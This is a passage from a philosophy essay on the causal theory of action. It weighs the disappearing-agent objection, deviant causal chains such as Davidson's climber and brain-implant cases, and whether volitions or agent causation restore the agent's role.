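Velleman and Bratman both assume that the standard story needs something extra. Mele, in a 2003 book, defends it as it is. He points out that a desire cannot be the agent, since agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do not. He concludes that talk of a motive playing the agent's role can only be a metaphor. Velleman can reasonably reply that a desire may play the role that makes someone count as an agent without being that person, just as a person digests food by means of organs without being those organs.

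Mele's other argument is stronger. He sees no reason to say that an agent who does not identify with his motive fails to participate in the action. The unwilling addict finds a dealer, hands over his money and prepares the syringe. He participates, though in a defective way, so the agent's role may be reduced, but he is not missing. Mele thinks that the agent is simply a human being who acts, and that the standard story was meant to explain what it is for such a being to act intentionally, not to explain autonomy, self-control or wholeheartedness. Philosophers can ask whether an extended version of the story explains these things, but it is unfair to reject the story because the short version does not.

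Markus Schlosser argued along the same lines in *Agency, Ownership, and the Standard Theory* (2010). He pointed out that human agency comes in many grades, from habitual reactions, through deliberate and self-controlled action, to autonomous action, whereas asking only whether the agent is present or missing leaves just two. Schlosser thinks that an agent participates wherever there is agency, and that the higher grades differ in which abilities the agent exercises. He compares the addict with patients who have anarchic hand syndrome, who report that one of their hands moves on its own. Compared with these movements, the addict's behaviour is plainly his own.

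Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, replies that the real objection is that many animals also have beliefs and desires that cause their behaviour, so the standard story cannot explain what is typical of human action, in particular why it is usually open to moral assessment. This objection does not depend on dividing agency into two grades. But the man who insulted his friend owes him an apology, even if he acted on a resolution he had not noticed. If so, moral assessment does not depend on whether an action is full-blooded or defective, and a theory of that difference would not explain why human action is usually open to moral assessment either.

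Velleman and Mele disagree less than they seem to. Like Mele, Velleman calls the defective cases actions, and his own remedy is a further mental state that works by causing things. If he is right, the alienation reading is a reason to extend the causal theory but not to abandon it.

### The passivity reading after Velleman

The passivity reading is a more serious threat because, if it is correct, adding another mental state will not help. Schlosser complains that its defenders "have not produced a single argument" and rely on intuition and metaphor. He also thinks that the word "happening" misleads them. When a man remembers something, something happens in the sense that an event occurs, but it does not follow that the remembering befalls him as an injustice does.

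Baril tries to supply an argument, drawing on a later paper by Frankfurt. Causal theorists divide bodily events into active ones, such as raising an arm, and passive ones, such as spasms. To be consistent, they must divide mental events too. Deliberating is active, while an obsessive thought is passive. After watching a horror film, Baril is sometimes seized by the thought that somebody is hiding in the closet and by an urge to check, and may go and look. Baril accepts that walking to the closet is an action. But the thought and the urge are passive, so they cannot make the walking active. Something else must make it active, and the causal theory has not identified it.

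The argument assumes that only something active can make a movement active. A causal theorist has no reason to accept this. Davidson's sunburn example applies again here, since the sun causes sunburn without being sunburnt. Similarly, a movement may be an action because of how mental states caused it, even if none of those states is something the agent does. The assumption also raises the question of where the thing that makes the walking active gets its own activity.

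Hu considers whether experience could support the passivity reading. When people act, they seem to themselves to be producing their movements, not watching their desires produce them. The philosopher Terence Horgan calls this the experience of "self-as-source". If it conflicts with the causal theory, either the theory is false or people are under an illusion whenever they act. Horgan sees no conflict. Similarly, warmth does not feel like the motion of molecules, but the feeling does not rule out that warmth is such motion.

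Martine Nida-Rümelin has answered this with the story of Alexa, who used to experience her actions as everyone does. After a strange transformation, she feels her wish for coffee and her belief about how to get it causing her body to move, which shocks and alienates her. Nida-Rümelin argues that such a marked change shows something about Alexa's earlier experience. Seeing something as round also means seeing it as not square, and experiencing oneself as the source of an action may likewise mean experiencing the action as not caused by one's mental states.

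Hu replies that the story assumes people can feel the difference between causation by events and causation by things. People don't seem to see this difference. "The ball broke the window" and "the ball's rapid flight broke the window" describe the same scene. Hu therefore turns to an experience people do have, flinching from pain. Flinching feels different from acting, but we can explain this without supposing that people perceive two kinds of causation. Pain is vivid, whereas people hardly feel their beliefs and intentions. Action also comes with a sense of control, which flinching lacks.

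A 2010 experiment by Dorit Wenke and colleagues bears on where this sense of control comes from. Participants pressed a left or right key according to the direction of an arrow. Before each arrow, the experimenters flashed another one, too briefly for anyone to notice, that pointed either the same way or the opposite way. A coloured patch appeared after each keypress, and its colour depended on whether the two arrows had matched. Participants could not have predicted the colour from the arrow they saw or the key they pressed, but they reported more control over the colours that followed matching arrows. This suggests that the sense of control depends partly on how easily a person selects a movement, and selection can be easy in a process that consists entirely of events. Alexa's distress may then come from losing her normal sense of control rather than from discovering something about the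 causes of her actions.

Hu concludes only that people cannot refute the causal theory by attending to what acting is like, so its opponents need another kind of argument. Hu does not claim to have shown that the theory can capture the agent's active part in an action. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares the objection to an older worry about the mind. If events in the brain are enough to cause a movement, there may seem to be nothing left for the mind to cause. Some philosophers reply that the two causes do not compete, for instance because the mental event is nothing over and above the event in the brain. Himmelreich notes that several such replies have received much less attention in the debate about agents. A causal theorist could say that when a man's desires and intentions cause him to apologise, this is how he himself brings the apology about.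 A defender of the passivity reading would then have to explain why the man and his states of mind should compete as causes of the apology.

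## Whether a volition keeps the causal chain from going astray

Davidson's climber had a reason to open his hands, and the reason caused them to open, yet he did not open them. Volitionists can explain this by saying that he never willed to. We can see how much this explains by comparing his case with four others:

1. A nervous climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him and his hand opens, but he never wills to open it.
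2. A second climber does will to open his hand. His willing unnerves him, and the hand opens before any motor command reaches it.
3. A machine detects that a man at a lecture wants to raise his arm, and raises it for him.
4. Nerves produce a volition in someone, or a surgeon implants one, and the person's body moves as willed.
5. A paralysed woman wills to move. An implant decodes her willing and moves a cursor or a limb to match.

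Moore, Ginet and Frankfurt explain these cases differently. Moore requires that a volition cause the movement directly. Ginet takes the volition to be an act already and requires that a reliable mechanism connect it with the body. Frankfurt does not appeal to volitions and asks whether the person is guiding the movement and could correct or stop it.

### Movement without willing

All three are right about the nervous climber, but the volitionists' explanation is the simplest. A causal theorist who appeals only to desires and beliefs has to distinguish two ways in which the same states can cause the same movement. Volitionists need only say that the climber did not have the volition people have when they let go of something on purpose.

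This works only if a volition is more than an intention to act now. Suppose the nervous climber, just before his nerves take over, forms the intention to open his hand now. Moore identifies volitions with such intentions, so he must say the climber willed to open his hand, which makes this a case of the second kind. Ginet and Zhu can say that he intended to let go but had not yet willed it, like James's man who intends to get out of a warm bed but stays there.

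Audi describes a man at a lecture who wants to ask a question and believes that raising his arm will get him the chance. This desire and belief trigger a machine, which lifts his arm just as it would have gone up if he had raised it. Audi notes that the man may be surprised by how his arm rises and may not feel that he is moving it. Volitionists say that he did not raise it, because he did not will anything.

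The machine is a harder case for other theories than it looks. Suppose that it would have lifted the man's left arm if he had wanted to raise that one, and that it stops whenever he changes his mind. The movement then depends on what he wants in as much detail as Peacocke and Bishop could ask for. Peacocke's rule that the chain must not run through another person's intentions does not apply, since the machine has no intentions. The guidance view also has trouble, because the movement can be corrected to fit the man's wishes, although the machine does the correcting.

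There is a good reason to side with the volitionists here. The man may also want to avoid looking foolish in front of the audience. Normally he would decide whether to ask his question, and he might decide not to even though he still wanted to. The machine raises his arm because he wants to ask, so he never gets the chance to decide. A machine that waited for his decision would be much more like a replacement for his nerves.

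Searle tries to rule out such accidents with an intention that refers to itself. Audi objects that small children can intend to raise their hands before they have any concept of an intention. Adults may also credit themselves with more detailed intentions than they had. If the machine lifts the man's arm unusually fast and someone asks whether he meant it to go up like that, he may answer that he intended it to go up in the normal way. Audi suspects that he has only just formed a belief about what he would have intended. A volition that the arm go up avoids both problems, because it has no such complicated content.

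### When willing itself unnerves

The second climber wills to open his hand, and his hand opens because he wills it, but he does not open it. Adding a volition to his desire and belief therefore does not rule out deviance, because it can occur between the volition and the movement of his hand.

Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, gives a general way to construct cases like this, in which an intention sets off an involuntary bodily response that happens to be just what the person intended. Her method concerns intentions, but it works equally well with any mental event that is distinct from the movement it causes. Chen argues that appealing to motor representations doesn't help either, because they too can cause the right movement by accident. Chen suggests that thoughts only bias the processes that produce movements, rather than producing movements themselves.

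A volitionist might hope that willing is too close to moving for anything to come between them. Magill groups volitions with the special intentions that other philosophers have introduced for the same purpose. Bishop's reply to Mitchell, that an intention might make someone move involuntarily at the last minute, applies to both volitions and these intentions. But in a passage Audi quotes, Ginet describes willing as a fluid activity that is concerned at each moment only with what the body is to do then, rather than as a single event at the start of a movement. A swimmer can decide all at once to swim another length, but cannot will all the strokes at once. Even so, the climber's first moment of willing alone could unnerve him, and his hand could open before the command reaches it.

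Moore can exclude this climber because the climber's volition did not *directly* cause his hand to open. But Brand excluded the nervous climber in the same way, with an intention in place of the volition. So any merit in this answer comes from the requirement of directness, not from the volition.

Ginet takes volitions to be acts, so he can say that the climber did something when he willed his hand to open, although he did not open it. The accident then comes between an act and its result, as it does when the gunman's shot stampedes the pigs. The deviance is therefore consequential, although it seemed basic.

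This seems to describe the climber better than saying that he did nothing. He tried to drop his partner, which the nervous climber never did, and it is natural to blame him for trying. Frankfurt can also say that the man's hand opening was not an action, because he was not guiding it. But the nervous climber was not guiding his hand either, so a defender of guidance has to distinguish the two men in some other way. The defender could say that only the second climber tried, if they can explain what trying is when nothing has moved yet.

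### Intermediate steps

Moore's requirement of directness raises a problem even when the causal chain does not go astray. Audi points out that, for all we know, there may normally be intermediate causes between a volition and a movement, and that the concept of action does not rule them out. Some may even be psychological, since a person may have to monitor a difficult movement while carrying it out.

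If "directly" means without any intermediate cause, then nobody ever acts, because a signal has to travel from the brain to the muscles. If it means without any *unusual* intermediate cause, Moore has to say which causes are unusual and why that should matter. He appeals to the legal notion of proximate cause, which does not require a proximate cause to be the last one before the effect. But courts usually apply this notion to the results of what someone has done, such as a death that follows a blow, and it is unclear how to use it to decide whether someone has acted at all.

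The paralysed woman's implant adds several unusual intermediate causes. Electrodes record her brain activity, software interprets it, and a motor or a screen produces the movement. Yet if the cursor goes where she wills, and she can turn it back when it drifts, it would be strange to deny that she is moving it. Keil raises the same objection to theories that forbid any gap between the mental cause and the movement, since people often act intentionally when there is one. Moore leaves the meaning of "direct" to empirical study, so he could accept the implant. But he would then be allowing a new route because it carries out her volitions properly, and "directly" would just mean "in the right way".

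The woman's case also raises the question of what volitions are directed at. If she wills her paralysed hand to move and the implant moves a cursor instead, the movement she willed does not occur. Perhaps with practice she learns to will the cursor itself to move. Yashin's patient, who controlled a robotic arm without giving it mental commands, may have been doing something like this. Moore holds that volitions are always directed at simple movements of one's own body, but he could extend this to any simple thing a person has learned to do.

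Ginet's theory fits her less well. His chapter *Voluntary Exertion of the Body* (1990) distinguishes voluntary exertions from mental actions such as silently saying something or forming an image. A mental action may affect the body, as when someone becomes sexually aroused by picturing a scene, but the bodily change is not part of the action. On this view, the woman's willing is an act, and the cursor's movement is an effect she has learned to produce by it. She can still move the cursor intentionally, just as people intentionally turn on lights by flipping switches, but moving it is not a basic action for her, even if it comes to feel immediate. If the implant stimulates her own arm muscles instead, she exerts her arm in much the same way as anyone else, except that electrodes rather than nerves activate the muscles.

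In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action*, Young returns to Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm. Wittgenstein also asked whether the willing is made up of kinaesthetic sensations, the sensations people have of their own limbs moving. A cursor gives its user no such sensations, so if the woman moves it by willing, her willing must be something else.

The implant and the lecture machine might contain much the same equipment. The volitionist can explain why the woman acts and the man does not by saying that the implant responds to willing, whereas the machine responds to wanting. This is probably the best argument for volitions that the five cases provide. The explanation also implies that an implant would be defective if it moved the cursor whenever she merely wished for or pictured the movement, even if she always liked where the cursor went.

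### A mechanism that ensures a match

Ginet responds to the second climber by requiring the volition to cause the exertion through the right kind of mechanism. According to Keil, the mechanism has to be "sufficiently match-ensuring", meaning that it generally makes the climber's body do what he wills. Nervousness does not do this, since his whole hand would probably have opened even if he had willed to open only one finger.

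This is very close to the sensitivity condition of Peacocke and Bishop. A mechanism that ensures that movements match volitions across a range of volitions meets this condition within that range. For example, if the climber had willed to open one finger, one finger would have opened.

The two conditions could still differ, because Ginet's mechanism apparently must be reliable over time. Magill quotes a test case from Peacocke. Suppose a substance in someone's brain keeps signals to the muscles from being scrambled, but is there only by luck. On most days the person's body does not do what he intends. Today the substance is present, and he raises his arm. Peacocke thinks he raises it intentionally, which seems right.

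If Ginet requires the mechanism to be reliable from day to day, he has to deny this. He could reply that the mechanism includes the substance, so today's mechanism does ensure a match. But then he requires only that today's movement would have varied with today's volition. His requirement is therefore either too strict or the sensitivity condition applied to volitions.

Applying it to volitions may still be an improvement, because it helps with Tännsjö's objection about kicking a ball. A volition to exert the leg in a certain way at this moment specifies more about the movement than an intention to kick does, so the movement has more to match. Both conditions leave open how wide the range must be. Suppose a faulty implant moves the cursor correctly up and down but confuses left and right. When the woman wills the cursor to go up and it does, she has surely moved it up, although the implant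 would have moved it the wrong way if she had willed it to go left.

Like the sensitivity condition, Ginet's requirement does not rule out cases involving a second agent. A neurophysiologist who reads a patient's volitions and stimulates his nerves to match them could be as reliable as any natural mechanism. Bishop's feedback condition does not rule out every such case either. Magill points out that some movements are too quick for feedback to help control them. An intervener might detect that someone intends to blink and trigger the blink. Since the mechanism involves no feedback, Bishop's condition is met, although the intervener has taken control from the person. The same objection applies if the intervener detects a volition to blink.

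Magill would keep Peacocke's rule against chains that run through another person's intentions. To defend it against Bishop's case of the assistant and the wires, Magill distinguishes depending on someone's intention from passing through it. The patient could not move if the assistant refused to hold the wires, but the signal passes through the wires and not through her decision to hold them. Similarly, if someone could block a person's movements with a switch but let some through, those movements would still be the person's own. So the woman can still act while her implant is on, even though an engineer can turn it off. If the engineer read the decoder's output and moved the cursor by hand, the movement would be the engineer's action. This distinction is useful, but it does not depend on volitions.

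Blinking is also a problem for the guidance view. Unlike Frankfurt's coasting driver, someone who blinks on purpose may have no time to intervene once the eyelid is moving. A volitionist can say that the person willed the blink. A defender of guidance might answer that the person could have stopped the blink just before it began, but this appeals to what happened before the movement, which Frankfurt thought we should not consider.

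### Volitions with the wrong causes

Audi also objects that a volition may itself have a deviant cause, which makes it unclear whether the resulting behaviour counts as action. Moore's requirement of directness concerns only the step from the volition to the movement. Suppose a climber panics at the thought of dropping his partner, and the panic makes him suddenly will his hand to open. The hand opens at once in the ordinary way. His volition directly caused the movement, so Moore has to say that he acted.

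Moore could say that this was not a real volition, since he describes volitions as the last executors of a person's intentions, desires and beliefs, and the panic did not execute anything. But the climber's desire to be rid of the weight did cause the volition, by way of the panic. So Moore would have to explain what it takes for desires and beliefs to cause a volition in the right way, which is the same problem that originally arose for intentions and movements. Audi notes that Moore is not alone in offering only the outline of a solution, and that most of *Act and Crime* does not depend on it.

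On Ginet's theory the panicking climber acts no matter what caused his volition, and this seems right. People do things in panic, as when a drowning swimmer clutches at her rescuer, and Magill cites Adam Morton's observation that nervousness can be part of the cause of an action. But it is doubtful whether the climber let go *in order to* be rid of the weight. Ginet would say that he did so only if he intended, of this act, that it help to satisfy his desire to be rid of the weight, and a man in a panic may have had no such intention. So Ginet can say that the climber acted, though not for the reason that led to his panic. This describes him better than Moore's theory does, and better than saying that his hand merely opened.

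The surgeon case is a harder test. Suppose a surgeon implants in a patient a volition to raise his arm, although the patient has no wish to raise it. It seems to the patient as if he makes the volition occur, so by Ginet's standard he acts, though not freely. How plausible this is depends on how much the surgeon implants. If volitions change from moment to moment, as Ginet says, a single implanted volition only starts the arm moving. The patient can then will it to stop or let it go on, and if he lets it go on, it is reasonable to say that he is raising it. But if the surgeon produces every volition until the arm is up, the patient contributes nothing, and his willing seems to be the means by which the surgeon raises the arm.

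Ginet can insist that the patient acts even then, but his only support is how the volition seems to the patient, and the surgeon has produced that too. More of the same experience will not persuade someone who doubts that it is enough to make an event an act. On the guidance view, the patient with one implanted volition is guiding his arm if he could stop it, and the patient with a whole series of them is not. This distinction seems correct, and Ginet's theory does not draw it, although he could say that only the first patient is free to stop.

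### After the movement, and without causes

Volitions do not solve the case of the gunman and the pigs. He willed to move his finger, and it moved as he willed, directly and through a reliable mechanism. Whatever kept the killing from being intentional happened after the shot. His volition concerned only his own body, so it did not specify how his victim would die. Keil mentions another type of case, which Mele calls tertiary waywardness, in which someone achieves his aim because he mistakes one person for another. Nothing may go wrong in the causal chain, and the fault lies in what he believes. Volitionists who want to say which results people bring about intentionally therefore need the same conditions on plans and control that other theorists need. On Ginet's theory, these conditions must also cover the second climber, since the opening of his hand is a result of his act.

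People can also plan on losing control. Magill discusses Peacocke's story about a servant of Freud who decides on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday, knowing that once he picks it up he will become nervous and drop it. On Wednesday he has forgotten this part of the plan and intends to break the vase in the ordinary way, but his nerves make him drop it first. Peacocke says that his letting go is intentional relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill replies that it was not an action at all, although on Monday the servant did intend it to happen. Volitionists can separate what he did from what he planned to have happen to him by saying that he willed to pick up the vase and had once counted on losing his grip as a result.

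Another way to deal with deviance is to deny that actions are movements with a special cause. Some followers of Anscombe hold that a movement is made an intentional action by the agent's practical knowledge of it, which is knowledge of what one is doing that does not come from observing oneself. Paul compares this knowledge to what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. In one example, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass of water to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and hits the glass. On this view, the shaking is not an action because he does not know it as something he is doing to distract her. Practical knowledge is not a separate mental event that could cause the movement in the wrong way.

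Paul argues that this theory faces its own problem of deviance, and adapts an example from Anscombe. Two gardeners pump water into the cistern of a house, knowing that the water is poisoned and that the gang of evil politicians inside will drink it. One gardener is pumping in order to kill them, while the other does not care about them and only wants his pay. Each knows, without observing himself, that he is poisoning them by pumping. If what people do intentionally depends only on this kind of knowledge, the second gardener poisons them just as intentionally as the first. Yet for him the poisoning was only a foreseen side effect. Paul calls this deviant formal causation.

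Followers of Anscombe may answer that the gardeners would give different replies if asked why they were poisoning the household. Paul objects that what people are disposed to say does not change what they did, and that something has to make their replies true. She also thinks we cannot separate the gardeners by their reasoning, since both took the poison into account and decided to pump anyway. The second could truthfully say that he is poisoning the household to earn his pay, because this is the only water there is. Her opponents could also accept that people intend everything they foresee, but they would then give up a distinction that most of us rely on.

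A causal theorist can say that an intention to poison the household guides only the first gardener. If the poison settled at the bottom of the well, the first would stir it up, while the second would go on pumping. Ginet's theory also survives Paul's objection, since he does not identify intentions with knowledge. The second gardener intends that his pumping will earn his pay but has no such intention about the poison. So a noncausal theory can avoid the objection, but Ginet's still has to explain how volitions cause movements.

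Baril offers a non-causal theory of control based on Frankfurt's work and claims that it solves the problem of basic deviance better than causal theories do. The theory replaces Frankfurt's appeal to a person's actual endorsement of a motive with an appeal to a disposition to endorse. The disposition cannot concern only the outcome, because a callous climber might be disposed to endorse the opening of his hand even though he did not open it.

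The following verdicts apply only to the movement of the body or the cursor, except where the table mentions the willing.

| Case | Executive volition | Intrinsic volition | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber who never wills to let go | Not an action, unless an intention to let go now counts as a volition | Not an action | Not an action, because he cannot stop it |
| Climber whose willing unnerves him | Not an action, but only because the volition must cause the movement directly | The willing is an act, but he does not open his hand | Not an action, because he cannot stop it |
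| Machine that detects a desire | Not an action | Not an action | Unclear if the machine follows every change in his wishes |
| Volition produced by nerves or a surgeon | An action, unless the person's reasons must cause the volition in the right way | An action, though perhaps unfree or not done for a reason | An action only if the person could stop or correct it |
| Paralysed person with an implant | An action only if "directly" allows for the implant | The willing is an act, and moving the cursor is a result she can intend | An action, because she can correct it |

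## Whether a volition puts the agent back into the story

In the harder cases of deviance, volitionists had to rely on directness or a reliable mechanism, which other theorists can use too. But volitionists might still be able to answer the objection that nobody acts in the standard story by appealing to volitions.

A person's desires may move him while he looks on, and a resolution may form in him without his noticing. It is much harder to imagine him looking on while he wills something. If willing is something people do, it cannot merely happen to them, and a story that includes an act of will also includes an agent who performs it. In the passage that The Information Philosopher reprints, Ginet writes that his volition seems to him to be an event that "does not just happen to me", and he holds that this quality is enough to make it an action.

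### One more event in the chain

On the passivity reading, causation by mental states never amounts to the agent doing something, even when the causal chain is not deviant. Executive volitions do not solve this problem. Suppose the driver who signals a turn has one of Moore's volitions. His desire and belief cause an intention, the intention causes a volition that his arm rise, and the volition causes the rising. Anyone who thinks the chain without the volition leaves out the driver's agency will think the same of the chain that includes it.

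Richard Taylor, an early defender of agent causation whom Himmelreich quotes, wrote in 1966 that he was never identical with any event or state that philosophers propose as the real cause of his act, including willing. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, argues more generally that the standard story is not a story of agency, and that adding further states of mind cannot make it one. Moore accepts the causal theory, so he can reply that the driver's acting consists in the right states causing his movement, but Davidson could give the same reply without volitions.

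Intrinsic volitions put a different kind of event in the chain. Baril argued that the passive thought of an intruder cannot make a walk to the closet active, so something else must. Ginet and McCann can say that the walker wills his steps, and that willing is active in itself. This satisfies a critic who thinks that activity has to start with something active, but not one who wanted to know how any event in a person could be that person's doing. The volitionist only asserts that volitions are the person's doing, without explaining how.

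### Whether the addict wills to take the drug

On the alienation reading, the agent is missing when he disowns the motives he acts on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug although he wants to act on his desire to refrain. Does he will to take it?

The addict does seem to will his action. He presses the plunger of the syringe, and on Moore's theory a volition causes this movement as it causes any other. On Ginet's theory, whether he wills it depends on how the movement seems to him. He may say that the craving drove him to it, but he would hardly say that his thumb went down by itself, as a patient with an anarchic hand might. So the story contains a volition, and the addict still disowns what he does. If Velleman is right that the addict takes no part in his action, then willing is not enough for taking part. Similarly, the man who insulted his friend presumably willed each sharp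 remark, but he had not noticed the resolution behind them.

A volitionist could deny that the addict wills anything. Some volitionists think people need an act of will to cross the gaps between their reasons, decisions and movements, and perhaps a craving leaves no gap to cross. This would explain why the addict feels like a bystander. But if bodily action depends on a volition, his injecting himself would then be no more an action than the jerking of the sleeper's arm. That is hard to believe, since he has to find a dealer and prepare a syringe.

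According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kane holds that a person torn between duty and temptation makes an effort of will to resist the temptation. The addict struggles too, so a volitionist might instead say that he is present in this effort and absent from the injection. But he wills both, so we need a reason for counting only the effort as his. The obvious reason is that he wants the effort to succeed, in which case his attitude to his motives, rather than his willing, distinguishes the two, as Frankfurt said. In Kane's later work, a torn person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice. The encyclopedia raises doubts about whether this is rational, but if it happens, an effort of will does not show which side the person is on.

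Volitionists can accept all this. They wanted to distinguish actions from mere movements, and the addict's injection is an action. They can agree with Mele that the addict participates in it, though defectively, and leave it to a theory like Velleman's or Bratman's to explain his alienation. So if volitions answer any version of the disappearing-agent objection, it is the passivity reading.

### The person as bearer of a volition

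Timothy O'Connor, who defends agent causation, and Randolph Clarke both object that theories like Ginet's leave the agent's control over a volition unexplained. A person has volitions, but people also have headaches and obsessive thoughts, and having these is not doing anything. Ginet says that a woman makes her free volition occur simply by being its subject. On the face of it, though, she is related to the volition as she is to a headache, and the two events differ only in what they are like. Ginet's theory does not account for what she contributes beyond having the volition.

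Ginet agrees that people make their basic actions happen and determine when they occur. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, objects that making something happen seems to be a way of causing it. If it is, Ginet's theory is causal after all, and if it is not, Ginet still has to explain control in some other way.

Ginet can reply that a volition is a different kind of event from a headache, because a person who has a volition is willing rather than suffering. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the woman must do something further to start her volition. It is less convincing as an account of control, since a surgeon could presumably cause a whole series of volitions in a patient.

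McCann replies that the activity of willing cannot be reduced to anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomas Pink and David Palmer also treat active control as fundamental. Defenders of agent causation are in a weak position to object, since they take a person's causing something to be equally basic.

The volitionist's best reply draws on O'Connor's own theory. For O'Connor, deciding to do something is causing oneself to have an intention to do it. The woman causes the intention, but she does not also cause her causing of it. So O'Connor must allow that she can be active in an event that she does not cause, and Ginet can ask why her volition should not be such an event. Pereboom recognizes this problem and says that, without some addition, he would class a view like O'Connor's as non-causal. Adapting an idea from Roderick Chisholm, he suggests that a person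 who causes her arm-raising thereby also brings about the event of her causing it. But if that is all it takes to bring about an event, a volitionist can say that a woman who wills thereby brings about her willing.

O'Connor's agent causes her intention, whereas Ginet's agent need not cause anything except in the sense that her volition causes it. On Lowe's version of volitionism, a woman does not cause her volition, but she does cause her arm to rise by willing, so she is more than the bearer of her volition.

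If free acts of will have no ordinary causes, as Lowe and Ginet hold, then presumably some brain events have none either, which we would not expect. According to the encyclopedia, there is little evidence that anyone ever performs an uncaused action, and some evidence that many everyday actions have causes. For example, Tony goes to buy a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she had not asked, he would not have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. This is the pattern we expect when one thing causes another, though a volitionist may say that her request gave Tony a reason without causing him to go.

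This worry is more about freedom than about whether anyone acts. If neuroscientists found a cause for every volition, Ginet could still say that people act, but he would have to conclude that they do not act freely. According to the encyclopedia, our current understanding gives little evidence about whether the brain leaves room for the kind of free action such theories describe.

### The person as cause

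Defenders of agent causation answer the passivity reading more directly. They say that when a woman raises her arm, she herself makes it rise, and her doing so does not consist in events within her causing it, so she does not need a special kind of event to represent her in the chain.

They argue that the causal theory would leave the woman out even if somebody solved the problem of deviance, because it would still only describe how her states produce movements. Pereboom makes a related argument using Mark Balaguer's example of Ralph, who is deciding whether to stay in Mayberry or move to New York. Ralph wants to play for the Giants and star on Broadway, but he also wants to marry Robbi Anna and manage a local restaurant. His motives are equally strong on each side, and he just decides to move. Nothing deviant occurs. But if only events cause things, and Ralph's desires and beliefs made the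 two decisions equally probable, then nothing, including Ralph, settled which one he would make. Velleman's desire to act in accordance with reasons does not help, because Ralph's reasons do not favour New York.

Pereboom aims this argument at theories of free will on which events cause decisions without making them inevitable. Himmelreich rightly treats it as a different problem from Melden's, although both go by the same name. Pereboom thinks the argument is weaker against causal theories of action in general. A theorist who believes that earlier events determine what people do can say that perfect ties almost never occur, and that someone facing one could settle it with a mental equivalent of throwing dice.

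Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, doubts that the argument works even against its intended target. He grants that nothing before Ralph's decision settled the matter, but holds that Ralph settled it just by making the decision. Pereboom answers that by settling he means an exercise of control, which a causal theorist has to explain by what causes what. Ginet does not have to explain control causally, so he can adopt Clarke's reply and say that Ralph settled the matter by willing.

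Agent causation also faces objections, two of which O'Connor discusses in *Agent-Causal Theories of Freedom*. The first is that an action happens at a particular time, but an agent does not. Ralph existed for years before he decided to move, so his existence cannot explain why he decided on a particular day. The second is the objection from luck. Until Ralph decided to move, he might equally have caused a decision to stay, and nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference. The agent-causal theorist can reply that the difference lies in how Ralph exercised his power, which is close to what volitionists say about willing.

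Pereboom thinks that agent causation of this undetermined kind fits badly with physics. Suppose that the laws of nature give a certain kind of movement a 32 per cent chance of occurring, and that free choices settle whether it occurs. It would be a wild coincidence if people chose it about 32 per cent of the time. He suggests that earlier events may instead determine what agents cause. Agents would still cause their actions, but without the undetermined choices that most defenders of agent causation wanted.

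Clarke's objection matters more for the problem of the missing agent. Water dissolves sugar and wrecking balls knock down walls, but many philosophers think that this kind of causing consists in events, such as the ball's swinging into the wall. The same may be true of people. Deviant causal chains may prevent us from defining a person's causing something in terms of events, but each case of it could still consist in events. So a causal theorist can accept that the woman causes her arm to rise, and the critic has to show that her causing it is fundamental. If causation by events is fundamental everywhere else, it is hard to see why people should be an exception. If causation by things is fundamental everywhere, the argument has little to do with action, and the same complaint would apply to a chemist who explains in terms of events how sugar dissolves.

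Agent causation does not solve the problem of deviance either. In an ordinary sense, the nervous climber caused his partner's fall, just as he might have caused an object to move by being pushed against it. Clarke therefore notes that philosophers may reserve the term "agent causation" for cases in which someone exercises a capacity to act purposively. The climber did not exercise that capacity, but explaining why not raises the original question again.

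### Whether an action has an inner part

Hornsby agrees that the standard story leaves the agent out, but she does not want to add the agent as an extra cause. In *Agency and Alienation* she argues that people cause the results of their actions but not the actions themselves. A driver who slams on her brakes, for example, makes the car stop. An action is somebody's doing something, so picking out the action usually picks out the person too. We feel that an agent would have to "butt in" among the events only because we began by describing them as if nobody were there.

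Hornsby finds an extreme case of this in Hume, who gave volitions a central role. Hume observed that a volition moves an arm only indirectly, by affecting nerves, muscles and "animal spirits", which people once thought carried signals through the body. He concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move the animal spirits. On this view, Hornsby says, agents are alienated even from their own bodies, since all they can do is produce effects in the brain that they never intended. She thinks modern neuroscience would not remove the mystery. She imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve impulses behind a man's arm movement from an account that never mentions him. Jane can understand how the arm came to move, but not what it is for the man to move it intentionally.

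The criticism applies to Moore's volitions, and to any act of will that comes before the movement and produces it. Hornsby herself helped develop the argument that people try whenever they act. But if trying is an inner event that causes the arm to rise, a neuroscientist can intervene between the two. To rule this out, Hornsby requires the arm's rising to be an exercise of the person's capacity to raise it at will. She accepts that this is circular because, unlike Bishop, she is not trying to explain action in terms that leave action out.

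Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, attacks the division of action into inner cause and outer movement with a dilemma. If all causation holds between events, then a woman's raising her arm and her arm's going up are either two events or one. If they are two, the raising comes first and happens inside her, so nobody can see anyone act. If they are one, the raising cannot cause the going up, yet "raise" seems to mean something like "cause to go up". Hornsby avoids the dilemma by treating raising an arm as an activity that the woman engages in for as long as her arm is rising. There is one event, and throughout it she is causing her arm to move upward. A gust of wind could lift her arm along the same path, but that would be a different sort of event.

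Jane's difficulty does not seem decisive. Someone who had a complete chemical account of what happens in a stomach, but had never heard of animals or food, might fail to recognise digestion, and we would not conclude that digestion is something more than the chemistry. The dilemma about two events is more troublesome, at least for Ginet, who relied on how willing feels and already had to answer the complaint that raising an arm does not feel like two events. Landry's patient, whose arm stayed still without his knowing it, may still suggest that there is an inner act. Hornsby can reply that the patient tried, and that someone thwarted his capacity by holding his arm down. Her criticism also does not count against Stuchlik's dual aspect theory, since he too thinks that in a successful action the willing is not a separate event that causes the movement.

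### Competing causes

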